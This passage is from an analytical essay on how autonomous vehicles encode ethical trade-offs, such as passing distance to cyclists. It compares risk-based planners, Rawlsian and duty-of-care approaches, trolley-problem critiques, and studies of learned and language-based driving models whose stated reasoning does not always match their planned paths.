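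Costs have the opposite weakness, which is that everything has a price. Enough saved travel time will eventually outweigh a serious risk to a cyclist unless something caps that risk. A simple formula from Goodall shows what goes into such a score. For a path X with possible outcomes x,

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X)

where s(x) is the severity of an outcome and P(x | X) is its probability if the car takes that path. The formula adds up expected harm, but it takes no account of who suffers it. A planner that cares about fairness needs more terms.

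### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, added such terms and published the code. Their software, developed at the Technical University of Munich, repeats four steps:

1. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current state and estimates, for each path, the risk to every road user nearby.
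2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity.
3. It scores the paths in the highest level that contains any.
4. The car follows the path with the lowest score for one time step, and the cycle starts again.

Risk here means the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The planner has to allow some risk, since a car that allowed none would never drive.

A neural network predicts the most likely path of each road user, with a bell curve of possible positions around it. From this, the planner calculates the probability that the car will collide with that road user. The model includes only the uncertainty in these predictions and leaves out mistakes in detecting objects and errors in steering.

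Harm runs from 0, where nobody is hurt, to 1, the greatest possible harm. It depends mainly on how abruptly a collision would change a person's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, that change is

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 · v_A · v_B · cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other, and the fraction in front makes the lighter party take most of the change. If a 1,500 kg car and a 90 kg cyclist collide at a relative speed of 36 km/h, the cyclist's velocity changes by about 34 km/h and the car's by about 2. A second formula converts this into harm:

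H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the constants from American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. H is the probability of at least a serious injury, and c_area reflects which part of the vehicle is hit. The model leaves out age, gender and property damage. Its designers did not want to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability, but they could not avoid the question entirely, because a scale based on "at least serious" injury counts a death and a broken thigh bone as the same harm.

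A path u brings a changing risk from moment to moment, and the planner uses the highest value along the way:

R(u) = max [p(u) · H(u)]

The planner checks each path's risk against a maximum acceptable risk, R_max. A path above the limit drops to a lower validity level, and the car may take it only if no higher-level path exists. For instance, if overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed R_max, the car stays behind them. Among valid paths, the total cost is J_Risk + J_Comfort + J_Mobility, so the planner can still trade risk against comfort and time. If no valid path is left, it counts only J_Risk.

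J_Risk combines four principles:

- The Bayes principle favours the lowest average risk: J_B = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n, for n road users.
- The equality principle favours similar risks: J_E is the sum of the differences |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over all pairs of road users, divided by the number of pairs.
- The maximin principle favours the path on which the worst possible harm is smallest, however unlikely that harm is: J_M = (largest H)^γ, with γ at least 1.
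- The responsibility principle gives less weight to people who created the danger: J_R = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is a degree of responsibility from 0 up to, but not including, 1.

The weights w then set how much each principle counts:

J_Risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

(The formula as printed has J_B again in the last place, but the text around it makes clear that J_R belongs there.)

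A road user can acquire responsibility by breaking a traffic rule, by having had other options (as the rear car usually has in a rear-end collision), or simply by bringing a heavy vehicle onto the road. Geisslinger and colleagues connect the last of these with work by Katherine Evans and others on the moral claims of different road users. To detect rule-breaking, the planner calculates the area each person could lawfully reach and treats a collision outside it as at least partly that person's responsibility. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that the planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life.

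The responsibility term, J_R, also has a flaw as printed, because it is not divided by the number of road users, n, as J_B is. With four people present, each person's risk counts for a quarter in J_B. A responsibility of 0.5 for one of them would more than cancel that person's share, and this part of the formula would reward the car for adding to that person's risk, which the paper says should never happen. Dividing J_R by n would fix this.

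Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios from American, European and Chinese roads, some recorded and some designed to be dangerous. They gave the principles equal weights and compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

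Among the 100 highest risks for each group, both planners that considered risk produced lower risks than the standard planner. Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner greatly reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and raised the risk to the car's occupants by a smaller amount. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the occupants because a collision hurts them more.

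The simulated crashes are weaker evidence. The total harm to people outside the car was similar for the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes, which is plausible. But then the clearest result is that the ethical planner lowers risk as measured by its own risk model, which it was designed to do. A test with a different harm model, or with traffic that reacts, would be better evidence of how the planner would perform on real roads.

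### Three paths past a cyclist

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of principle. Suppose a car can pass a cyclist on path A, B or C, with these risks in units of expected harm:

| Path | Occupant | Cyclist | Total | Larger of the two | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 0 |

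The software selects A if its rule minimises total risk, B if it minimises the worst individual risk, and C if it makes risks equal. Engineers who agree on every number in the table could therefore still build cars that drive differently, because they chose different rules.

Path C is an odd choice, because both people are safer on B. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality: a strict egalitarian would make everyone worse off to close a gap. This can happen even when equality is only part of the score. If the score is the average risk plus the difference, with equal weights, A scores 4.25, B scores 2.85 and C scores 2.5, so C is still chosen because its score is lowest. B is chosen once the average counts more than about 1.6 times as much as the difference, and A once it counts more than 8 times as much. A sensible safeguard would be to discard any path that is worse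 for everyone than some other path before scoring the rest. A cap on individual risk also removes paths before scoring, and a cap of 2.8 would rule out A.

The Munich planner's definitions differ from this example in two ways. J_B uses the average instead of the total, which doesn't change the order of the paths. More importantly, J_M ranks the paths by worst harm instead of worst risk. If one unit in the table is a thousandth on the planner's scale, the cyclist's 3.0 on A could be a 0.5% chance of a harm of 0.6. On B, where the car leaves more room but goes faster, the cyclist's 2.4 could be a 0.3% chance of a harm of 0.8. On C, the 2.5 could be a 0.5% chance of a harm of 0.5. If the occupant would suffer less harm than the cyclist on every path, J_M picks C and puts B last, although B has the smallest worst risk.

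Whoever chooses the exponent γ also decides how strongly the car avoids a severe injury that will almost certainly not happen, though γ looks like a technical setting. A harm of 0.5 is 200 times as large as a risk of 0.0025, so with γ = 1 the maximin term would far outweigh the others. With γ = 10, a harm of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.001, while a harm of 0.8 shrinks only to about 0.11.

The 2022 paper leaves the final weights and R_max to a future social consensus. In *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, Geisslinger (2024) derived weights from a survey of people's preferences.

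### Leben's Rawlsian algorithm

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed a purer version of maximin in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017), as an alternative to minimising total harm. Leben draws on John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept for their society if they did not know what their position in it would be. Rawls thought they would choose the rules under which the worst-off do best. Leben applies the same reasoning to everyone a crash might kill.

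Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road. If the car brakes in its lane, it hits them, and each pedestrian has a 5% chance of survival while the passenger has 99%. If it swerves into a wall, the passenger has a 1% chance and the pedestrians have 99% each. The algorithm takes the lowest survival probability under each action, 5% for braking and 1% for swerving, and chooses the action with the higher of the two, so the car brakes. If the lowest values tie, the algorithm compares the next lowest, and if all the values tie, it chooses at random.

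By these numbers, braking leads to about 3.8 expected deaths and swerving to about 1. If the 5% and the 1% were swapped, the car would swerve, so a difference of a few percentage points determines whether four people probably die. Leben replies that any moral rule gives strange results in some cases if a machine follows it consistently, and that the verdict may look better to people who do not know which of the five they will be.

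I don't think the second reply works. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five would have about a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves, so a self-interested person would choose swerving. The economist John Harsanyi made this objection to Rawls's theory in general. Rawls could answer that the people in his thought experiment do not know the odds, but Leben's car needs the odds to apply the rule.

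Leben also considers whether the algorithm would reward people for being fragile, since it protects whoever is most likely to die. He answers that such dilemmas are too rare for anyone to give up a helmet over them. This is a reasonable prediction about behaviour, but the algorithm is still unfair to the helmeted cyclist whom the car hits. Minimising harm has the same problem. D'Amato and colleagues cite Patrick Lin's point that a harm-minimising car would steer towards a cyclist with a helmet rather than one without.

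Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, raises different objections. A car may be unable to detect how many people are in its way, let alone estimate each person's chance of survival. Leben's algorithm also assumes that engineers write explicit rules for crashes, but much driving software is a neural network without such rules. Keeling's deeper objection is that Leben confuses explaining what makes an action right with giving instructions for deciding, which are separate jobs for a moral theory. A utilitarian can believe that only happiness matters and still advise people to act from kindness instead of calculating. Similarly, protecting the worst-off could be a good standard for judging a fleet even if no car computes a survival probability.

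The Munich planner is a partial answer to the engineering objection. It uses a neural network for prediction and an explicit formula to choose between paths, so a learned system and a written criterion can work together. The objection about knowledge remains, because the formula does not include the risk to a pedestrian the sensors miss.

### The duties drivers already have

Chris Gerdes, a Stanford engineer and co-author of D'Amato and colleagues' paper, thinks developers should stop trying to calculate which crash would be best. Human drivers already owe each other a duty of care, which traffic codes and courts have refined for more than a century. Gerdes's *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles* makes this duty the car's main safety goal.

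D'Amato and colleagues turn the duty of care into ranked principles. The car must meet this duty to every road user, and may not breach it towards one person to resolve a conflict with another. It may break a traffic rule only to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, and only when no lawful manoeuvre would do so, obeying would cause greater harm, and nobody else loses the protection they are owed. Otherwise it must obey explicit rules. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may keep traffic moving if the risk is reasonable, for example by crossing the centre line to pass a double-parked van.

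The planner implements the ethical criterion with three zones around the car. If other road users stay outside the largest zone, the ride is comfortable. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that the duty of care requires, and it changes with speed, weather and the type of road user. The smallest, the collision zone, is roughly the car plus a margin for sensor error. The planner must not choose a path that brings a road user into the middle zone who isn't already there.

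Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a two-lane road with a double yellow line, too close for the autonomous car to stop. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line, avoids the pedestrian and returns. If another vehicle is coming, the autonomous car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can, even though it will hit the pedestrian. It does not compare the likely injuries. It would probably also brake in Leben's case, because an evasive path must end in a safe state, which rules out hitting a wall.

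In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that people who follow the rules should have nothing to fear from self-driving cars. If somebody runs a red light, the car should do all it can to avoid hitting them without involving anyone else in a collision. Gerdes also argues that nobody can predict the injuries from a crash well enough to trade one person's against another's. American law seems to support an exception to traffic rules in emergencies. In a California case about reckless driving to a hospital, the judge wrote that no one need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

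The proposal is much easier to build and inspect than a calculation of everyone's survival. It also respects a strong intuition that a bystander should not be harmed because of someone else's mistake. But it ignores how severe each harm would be. If swerving would force an oncoming driver to brake sharply, and staying in lane would kill a child, most people would want the car to swerve. Whether it may do so depends on the size of the middle zone, so choosing that size in metres is a moral decision. D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that too large a zone would rule out useful escapes.

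The principles also don't specify how to share the risk that remains when everyone is outside the middle zone. If both 60 and 90 centimetres satisfy the duty to a cyclist, the principles allow either. Gerdes says that the approach leaves developers some freedom to differ. The principles also leave open how much of the risk the passenger should bear. Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether a car should expose its own passengers to a small risk to spare others an equal or greater one. The duty of care sets a minimum for how the car treats other people, and a cost function could still be used to choose among the options that meet it.

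### Whether moral judgement can be codified

All of these proposals assume that engineers can write down enough of morality to guide a car. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser dispute that assumption in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. They argue that no list of rules captures moral judgement, because a good person also sees when a rule does not fit the case. A machine that can only follow rules would therefore lack an essential part of moral judgement.

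Goodall notes that a rule against ever harming a human would forbid a car from braking suddenly, since that can cause whiplash, and might even stop it from leaving the driveway. Engineers could add exceptions, but new road designs and freak accidents would keep producing cases nobody had thought of.

A car arguably needs only the part of morality that applies to driving, and not, for example, the ability to decide whether to keep a promise or forgive a friend. Driving is also one of the most heavily regulated human activities, so regulations already codify much of what the car needs. Gerdes says that a car's duty of care consists of a few simple rules, such as keeping a safe following distance and driving at a reasonable speed. D'Amato and colleagues cite the legal scholar Henry Prakken, who argued that the legal and ethical requirements for driving almost completely coincide.

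This reply succeeds against the idea that a car must be a moral judge before it can drive acceptably. But someone still has to translate "reasonable" into numbers. American law requires drivers to stay in their lane "as nearly as practicable", and a Texas appeals court had to clarify that a driver may drift out of it to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. An engineer who writes that exception into software uses the same judgement as the court did, but in advance and for thousands of cars. If Purves, Jenkins and Strawser are right, the software will still meet cases that its rule doesn't fit. The practical question is how often this happens and how bad the results are compared with those of human drivers, who also misjudge things.

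### The dispute over trolley cases

If driving needs only a few rules, thought experiments about runaway trolleys may not help in writing them. Critics have given several reasons to think such experiments can't help.

Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car would ever have to choose whom to hit. A slow car can usually stop, and one going too fast to stop probably has too little control left to choose. Rebecca Davnall argues that hard braking is always the safest response when someone is within the stopping distance of a car in working order. Keeling replies that even an unrealistic case can isolate one moral factor, just as the ideal gas law describes how pressure depends on temperature although no real gas is ideal.

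In Keeling's example, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. If the car brakes, the crowd will die; if it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill one person and save the others. The car would have to accelerate if avoiding harm were all that mattered. Keeling thinks it is permitted to brake, which suggests that killing someone differs morally from letting people die. The example is a useful test for a cost function. The Munich planner would probably not hit the motorcyclist, but only because it calculates just the risk of collisions involving the car and so ignores the danger to the crowd. If an engineer extended the calculation to crashes between other people, the planner could favour ramming the motorcyclist.

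Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected in 2016 to the certainty of trolley cases, arguing that reasoning about risk is a different kind of reasoning. Goodall, who preferred to treat the problem as risk management, made a similar point that year. Krügel also complains that deterministic dilemmas still dominate the debate. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car should choose the action with the highest value of

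Σ cr(ωᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

Here cr(ωᵢ) is the probability the car assigns to the world being in state ωᵢ, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of what would happen if it took that action in that state. The car calculates cr from sensor data and predictions. People have to decide what is valuable, and so define u, before the car can maximise expected value. Trolley cases help them do this.

That seems right about killing and letting die, but less so about fairness. If a danger will hit exactly one of two people, giving each a 50% chance of being hit seems fairer than giving one of them 99%, even though one person is hit either way. Keeling could count a fair chance as part of the outcome, since the model allows it. But trolley cases don't involve chances, so they can't show how much fair chances matter, which is what we need to know for the equality term in the Munich planner.

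Trolley cases also leave out fault. The people on the tracks are all equally innocent, while real crashes often happen because someone was reckless. Antti Kauppinen and Frances Kamm, a leading writer on the trolley problem, both think that a person who caused the danger may have to bear more of it. Keeling grants that trolley cases cannot give the whole answer but denies that this makes them irrelevant. Himmelreich also objects that people disagree about morality and so need a political compromise. This objection is more about who should decide than about the cases themselves.

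Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, is now more favorable to comparing crashes with trolley cases, since even listing their differences helps to identify what matters in crashes. He recommends trolley cases as one method among several. He also reports an older complaint from the novelist Dorothy Allison, who was asked whether to use the only lifeboat to save five drowning people or one. Allison wanted to know why there weren't more lifeboats. The equivalent question for a car is why it was going so fast past a row of parked cars. A planner with a sensible R_max should have slowed down several seconds earlier.

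Engineers have already drawn on the trolley literature. D'Amato and colleagues present their principles as an end to "endless philosophical debate", but they use Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on the trolley problem to support the ban on sacrificing one road user for another.

### The statistical trolley problem

Risk calculations raise something like a trolley problem at the level of the fleet. In an example from Geisslinger's dissertation, a car is in the middle lane with a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right increases the risk to the cyclist, while moving left increases the risk to the car's occupants.

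Suppose a fleet passes cyclists 10 million times a year with oncoming traffic in the other lane. An update moves each car slightly closer to the cyclist. The cyclist's chance of injury rises from 1 in a million to 1.3 in a million per pass, while the oncoming driver's falls from 0.5 to 0.1 in a million. On average, three more cyclists and four fewer drivers are hurt each year. These numbers are invented, but the choice has the structure of the trolley problem, because the update reduces total injuries while injuring some people who would otherwise have been unharmed. In 2019, Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan compared such choices to bull bars, the rigid bars on the front of some cars that can protect the vehicle but increase the harm to pedestrians.

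The number of injuries in each group is fairly predictable across a whole fleet, which weakens the objection that trolley cases involve certainty while driving involves risk. The company still cannot know who will be hurt, and that may matter morally. If everybody cycled and drove equally often, the update would lower everyone's risk, so each person would have a selfish reason to accept it, but someone who only cycles would face more danger without any benefit.

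A 2014 patent by Dmitri Dolgov and Chris Urmson describes a self-driving car that, when between a large truck and a small car, moves away from the truck and toward the small car. This is probably safer overall, since hitting the truck would be worse. Over millions of miles, though, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and drivers of small cars may well be poorer.

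Commercial pressure could have a similar effect. Geisslinger notes that people prefer cars that put their own passengers first, which gives manufacturers a reason to program cars to stay further from trucks than from cyclists. If they do, collisions with trucks should fall faster than other kinds of crash as automated cars become more common.

A modest shift would be hard to detect in crash records. If a software change had raised Waymo's nine injury crashes with cyclists by a third, the total would have been twelve, an increase that could easily be due to chance. An inspector would learn more, and sooner, from the distances and weights in the planner, if any are written there.

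## Rules that a vehicle learns from data

A learned policy uses a neural network to turn sensor data into a path. The room the car leaves for a cyclist depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. No single parameter represents that distance alone, so an inspector may not find a passing distance to read. A training program sets the parameters, but engineers choose the data and the measure of success. Those choices can settle a trade-off between people that nobody on the team has discussed.

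### Copying, scoring and comparing

Most end-to-end systems, which go from sensor data to vehicle motion in one learned step, imitate recordings of human drivers, according to *DriveZero* (2026). The training program compares the network's path with the one the human took and adjusts the parameters to narrow the gap. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, measure the gap by average displacement error:

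ADE = (1/T) Σ ‖a_t − a*_t‖

Here a_t is the planned position at time step t, a*_t is the human driver's position, and T is the number of steps. The formula does not mention cyclists. But suppose that six in ten of the recorded drivers pass cyclists at 90 centimetres and the other four at 150, and that nothing in the scene predicts which they will do. A network that has to produce a single path does best by this measure at 90 centimetres, because each centimetre further out adds error on six passes and removes it on four. If the engineers had squared the errors, which is also common, the best answer would be the average, 114 centimetres. A technical choice between two error measures would then move the car by 24 centimetres. (A network that produces a range of paths could keep the mix.)

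Recordings are also incomplete. *DriveZero* points out that each recorded scene contains only one future, even where several actions would have been valid, and that dangerous deviations and recoveries are rare. A network that learns to pass cyclists closely by copying recorded drivers is trained on thousands of passes that ended well and hardly any in which the cyclist wobbled.

In reinforcement learning, the network drives in simulation and gradually does more of what earns it points. *DriveZero* trains a camera-only planner on simulated drives instead of human paths, and reports better driving than in the recordings from which its simulations start. The points set the trade-off between risk and delay, just as a written planner's penalties do.

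Leaving an event out of the points also affects what a vehicle can learn. *Commit2Drive* (2026), a driving model that puts its decisions into words, does not count certain collisions with a vehicle following behind, because a follower replayed from a recording cannot react when the car slows down. This exclusion is sensible for replayed traffic, but a policy trained on such a count would not learn from it to avoid braking hard in front of another driver.

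Preference training teaches a driving policy by comparing paths. *DriveDPO* (2025) samples several paths from a policy and trains it to favour those that are human-like and safe over those that are human-like but risky. This requires a threshold for what counts as safe, so whoever sets the threshold decides which human driving habits the policy keeps.

Developers combine these methods. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "Critic" models that analyse driving and produce signals for training other models. One learned system then evaluates another, and human judgement enters at an earlier stage, through whatever the Critic learned from.

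### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, tried to teach a policy moral preferences directly. Their component would take over only when braking could not prevent a collision, and would then choose whether to keep course, swerve left or swerve right. They wrote 200 scenarios, each a list of 40 numbers describing things such as the car's speed, its passengers, and the pedestrians in each possible direction.

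Two people from a college population, neither with any training in ethics, looked at pairs of paths and picked the more ethically appropriate one. A small network called a reward model then learned to give each path a score R, using the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that a rater picks A, and a one-point lead for A means a 73% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The policy was then trained for two million steps, with the reward model supplying 70% of its reward and a fixed safety score the other 30%. The finished policy always takes its top-rated action, so the car can act every time on a preference that won only a narrow majority of comparisons.

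Mbrice and colleagues compared the policy with two written rules. Their "Kantian" rule was to keep course in all 200 scenarios, so, as they acknowledge, learning it showed only that the software worked. Their "utilitarian" rule was to hit the fewest pedestrians. The policy trained on human preferences followed this rule in 17 of 40 test scenarios (42.5%). When they trained on the simulated environment's own reward instead of human feedback, agreement with the rule peaked at 90.3%. They conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction, and that the policy learned these preferences accurately.

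That conclusion is doubtful. The policy trained on preferences never swerved left, although the utilitarian rule required this in half the scenarios. A preference for self-sacrifice or for staying in lane does not explain why a car would swerve right but never left. A likelier cause is that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, which Mbrice and colleagues also report. And since their rule counts only pedestrians, a car that sacrificed its passengers to save pedestrians would be following it.

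The comparison with 90.3% is also imprecise, because the two numbers probably come from different measurements. The 90.3% figure is the highest point on a training curve and cannot be a share of 40 scenarios. The policy with the better score learned from a reward that engineers had written, so it is closer to a written rule than to a moral view learned from people.

Mbrice and colleagues do not generalise beyond their two raters. Each scenario was a single decision based on a list of numbers, with no simulated car driving through it. The experiment still shows that a few people's comparisons can pull a policy far from the rule its designers intended, and that the designers may then struggle to explain why.

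### Checking a path against people's reasons

Another approach leaves the policy alone and checks the paths it plans. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, start from the idea of meaningful human control, which requires an automated system to respond to the reasons of the people concerned. Their car is behind a slow cyclist on a narrow road, where overtaking means entering the oncoming lane. The supervisor scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 for each of three people:

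- The policymaker wants the car in its lane. The score is 1 there and falls to e^(−0.2d) when the car is d metres over the centre line.
- The driver wants to get on. After ten seconds close behind the cyclist, the score falls to e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of further seconds.
- The cyclist wants room, and the score falls as the car comes closer than 8 metres. It falls further once the car has followed closely for five seconds.

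If any score drops below 0.7, the car looks for a new path and may lower the penalty for using the forbidden lane. In the one simulated scenario, the car without the supervisor followed the cyclist to the end, which took 35 seconds. With the supervisor, the driver's score triggered a new plan at 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and finished in 18 seconds.

The distances and waiting times come from studies of cyclists and drivers, but the 0.2 is a setting that anyone can adjust. Nobody argued that one metre over the centre line should count the same as one extra second of waiting, but because the 0.2 is the same for everyone, the first lowers the policymaker's score to 0.82 and the second lowers the driver's score to 0.82 as well.

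A companion paper, *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025), compares four paths by a weighted sum of such scores. With equal weights, the path that passed closest to the cyclist scored highest and the path that stayed behind the cyclist scored lowest. The closest pass seems to have won because the formulas give little credit for extra distance from the cyclist and take off more for moving further over the centre line. With the 8-metre threshold, a car one metre from the cyclist scores about 0.25 on distance and a car two metres away about 0.30, although that metre matters most to the cyclist. A second metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score from 0.82 to 0.67.

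Small changes in the weights could switch the winning path. The method multiplies each path's total by a balance factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal, which is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone. But the factor depends only on the weights, so for any given weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number and cannot change which path wins.

This kind of check can be added to a learned planner without access to the network's parameters. An inspector can also start from the path a car took and look for weights under which that path would have ranked best. Those weights would summarise how the car drives, but they might not exist anywhere in its software.

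### Language models and the Moral Machine

A system that handles language might be able to state its own moral considerations. In early tests of this, researchers gave ordinary language models dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that the models often refused to answer at first.

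Kazuhiro Takemoto's earlier work with a few models suggested that larger ones come closer to human answers. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on up to 10,000 dilemmas each. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including age, number of people, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much each factor affected a model's choices, then how far those nine values were from the human average. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human average, and models that reasoned at length before answering did better, especially the small ones.

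By the same trend, a model with 2 billion parameters would be nearly twice as far from the human average as one with a trillion. This matters for cars because their computers have to run small models. However, the trend accounts for only half of the variation between models. Being close to the average is also a questionable goal, because the nine factors include social status and physical fitness, and a model can get closer by copying the weight people gave to a pedestrian's status. The tests also measure written answers, which need not determine where a car drives.

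### Driving models that reason in words

Some driving models of 2025 and 2026 produce both written reasoning and a path. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that in NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, a language component writes out its reasoning about the scene and another component then generates the path. The model's successor for use inside cars, Alpamayo 2 Edge, has 2 billion parameters and takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to path. According to NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026), it writes reasoning only when needed, to save computing during routine driving, so there may be no written reasons to inspect after the car passes a cyclist in ordinary conditions.

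*Commit2Drive* uses a much smaller vocabulary. Its model outputs an instruction to stop, slow down, keep the same speed or accelerate, along with a target speed or stopping distance. This output is meant as a commitment that the path then carries out. The output could record that the car slowed to 4 metres per second, but not that it did so for the sake of a cyclist.

The written reasoning can be nearly irrelevant to the driving. Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained models on about 50,000 samples from real driving, with reasoning attached, and then removed or altered parts of the system. These are the scores over three seconds of simulated driving among replayed traffic, where higher is better:

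| Version of the model | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Images, driving data and written reasoning | 92.38 |
| No written reasoning | 92.60 |
| No written reasoning and no images | 92.54 |
| Contradictory decision swapped into the reasoning | 92.17 |
| Images and reasoning, but no data on speed, past path or route | 79.19 |

The model was mostly continuing its own recent motion. When Song and colleagues mirrored the sideways part of that motion, every output they inspected contained a correct argument for going one way and a planned path going the other. The blind model's score also shows a flaw in the benchmark. If a model can do well without seeing the road, the benchmark cannot reveal much about how a car treats cyclists.

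Foutter and colleagues found a similar but looser disconnect between reasoning and path in Alpamayo. They compared 200 outputs from before and after reinforcement learning. The paths often came closer to the human driver's even when the reasoning was no better or had become worse. They then trained a model with a critic that rewards agreement between the scene, each step of the reasoning, and the path. This model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to rare situations edited into the images. So the disconnect results at least partly from how developers train these models. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could still write a perfectly consistent account while computing its path some other way.

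*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about moral considerations. The researchers gave three versions of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 a simulated scene with a cyclist ahead and road markings that forbade overtaking. Most experts in an earlier study had recommended overtaking anyway. Without further guidance, every version stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs. The researchers then added a list of 13 considerations, such as safety, legality, fairness and comfort, with physical safety always first. With this list, the full-size model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, and in all 30 when the prompt also told it to reason step by step. The smallest version rarely overtook.

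The researchers next added an oncoming car and varied the details. The model overtook more often when the oncoming car was further away, which is reassuring. It also overtook more with another vehicle waiting behind, and less when the passenger was in a hurry, which surprised the researchers. The biggest effect came from asking the model to keep its explanation to a few sentences, which has no moral bearing on whether to pass a cyclist. In one version of the scene, this request cut overtaking from 93% of runs to zero. With no other traffic, the same request made overtaking more common, so it was not simply making the model cautious.

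### Regularities and rules

A regularity is a pattern that an observer can describe, such as "this car passes cyclists at about 110 centimetres". It doesn't require the system to follow an instruction, just as water follows none when it runs downhill. A system has a rule in a stronger sense if it contains a representation of the passing distance that guides its choice of path, so that changing the representation changes the driving. A minimum distance written into a planner is an example. A rule is the system's own in a still stronger sense if the system can recognise a case where the rule is wrong and revise it for that reason.

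To find out whether a system represents a rule, researchers have to intervene in it. Foutter and colleagues give the example of changing a model's stated decision from keeping its lane to turning right. If the text controls the driving, the car turns right. Song and colleagues made a similar swap, and their models drove as before, so the stated decisions were not rules that the driving followed. This doesn't prove that the models had no rules. A network might represent clearance to cyclists in its internal activity even if its text output never mentions it, and a researcher would have to find and alter that activity to confirm this.

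In the overtaking test, GPT-4.1 came closer to following reasons, because the list of considerations changed what it did. But the researchers wrote the list and put safety at the top. The model did not examine whether that order was right, and a request for brevity could undo the effect. None of these systems has anything like Kantian autonomy. Even when a manufacturer retrains a policy because cyclists complained, the people at the company, not the vehicle, revise the rule.

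A written minimum applies to anything the sensors classify as a cyclist, but a learned regularity may hold for ordinary bicycles and fail for a cargo bike or a hand-powered tricycle if the training data contained few of them. Waymo (2026) warns that pure end-to-end networks risk "black box failures" because it is hard to understand how they reach decisions. Its own onboard driver is a learned model, but a separate validator checks the output. In *Waymo AI*, a personal write-up of the company's account, bengravell presumes that engineers wrote the validator by hand.

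### Whether two cars of one model can diverge

Developers describe training that is shared across cars. If each car learned separately, even a regularity would make it different from its neighbours. Waymo (2023) wrote that each software update undergoes rigorous testing and then improves the driver across the entire fleet. Its more recent accounts describe large "teacher" models that train smaller "student" models to fit on a car's computer, and Critic models that search driving logs for problems to use in further training. One car's bad pass can therefore change how that car drives, but through shared training that changes the other cars too. NVIDIA likewise describes reinforcement learning in a simulator before the model goes into a vehicle.

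Pooling experience across vehicles makes statistical sense because injury-causing crashes are too rare for one car to learn about them from its own record. At Waymo's reported crash rate, a car that drives 60,000 miles a year would be in such a crash about once every 25 years, and it would wear out long before then.

Cars with identical software can behave differently because some models generate their output partly at random. GPT-4.1, for example, overtook in 20 of 30 runs with the same prompt. Two cars whose behavior differs only by chance have the same policy.

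For two cars of the same model to acquire lastingly different rules, several things would have to change:

- The cars would have to adjust their parameters in service, or consult a stored memory of their own journeys when planning.
- The changes would have to survive the next update, which would otherwise replace them with the fleet's common version.
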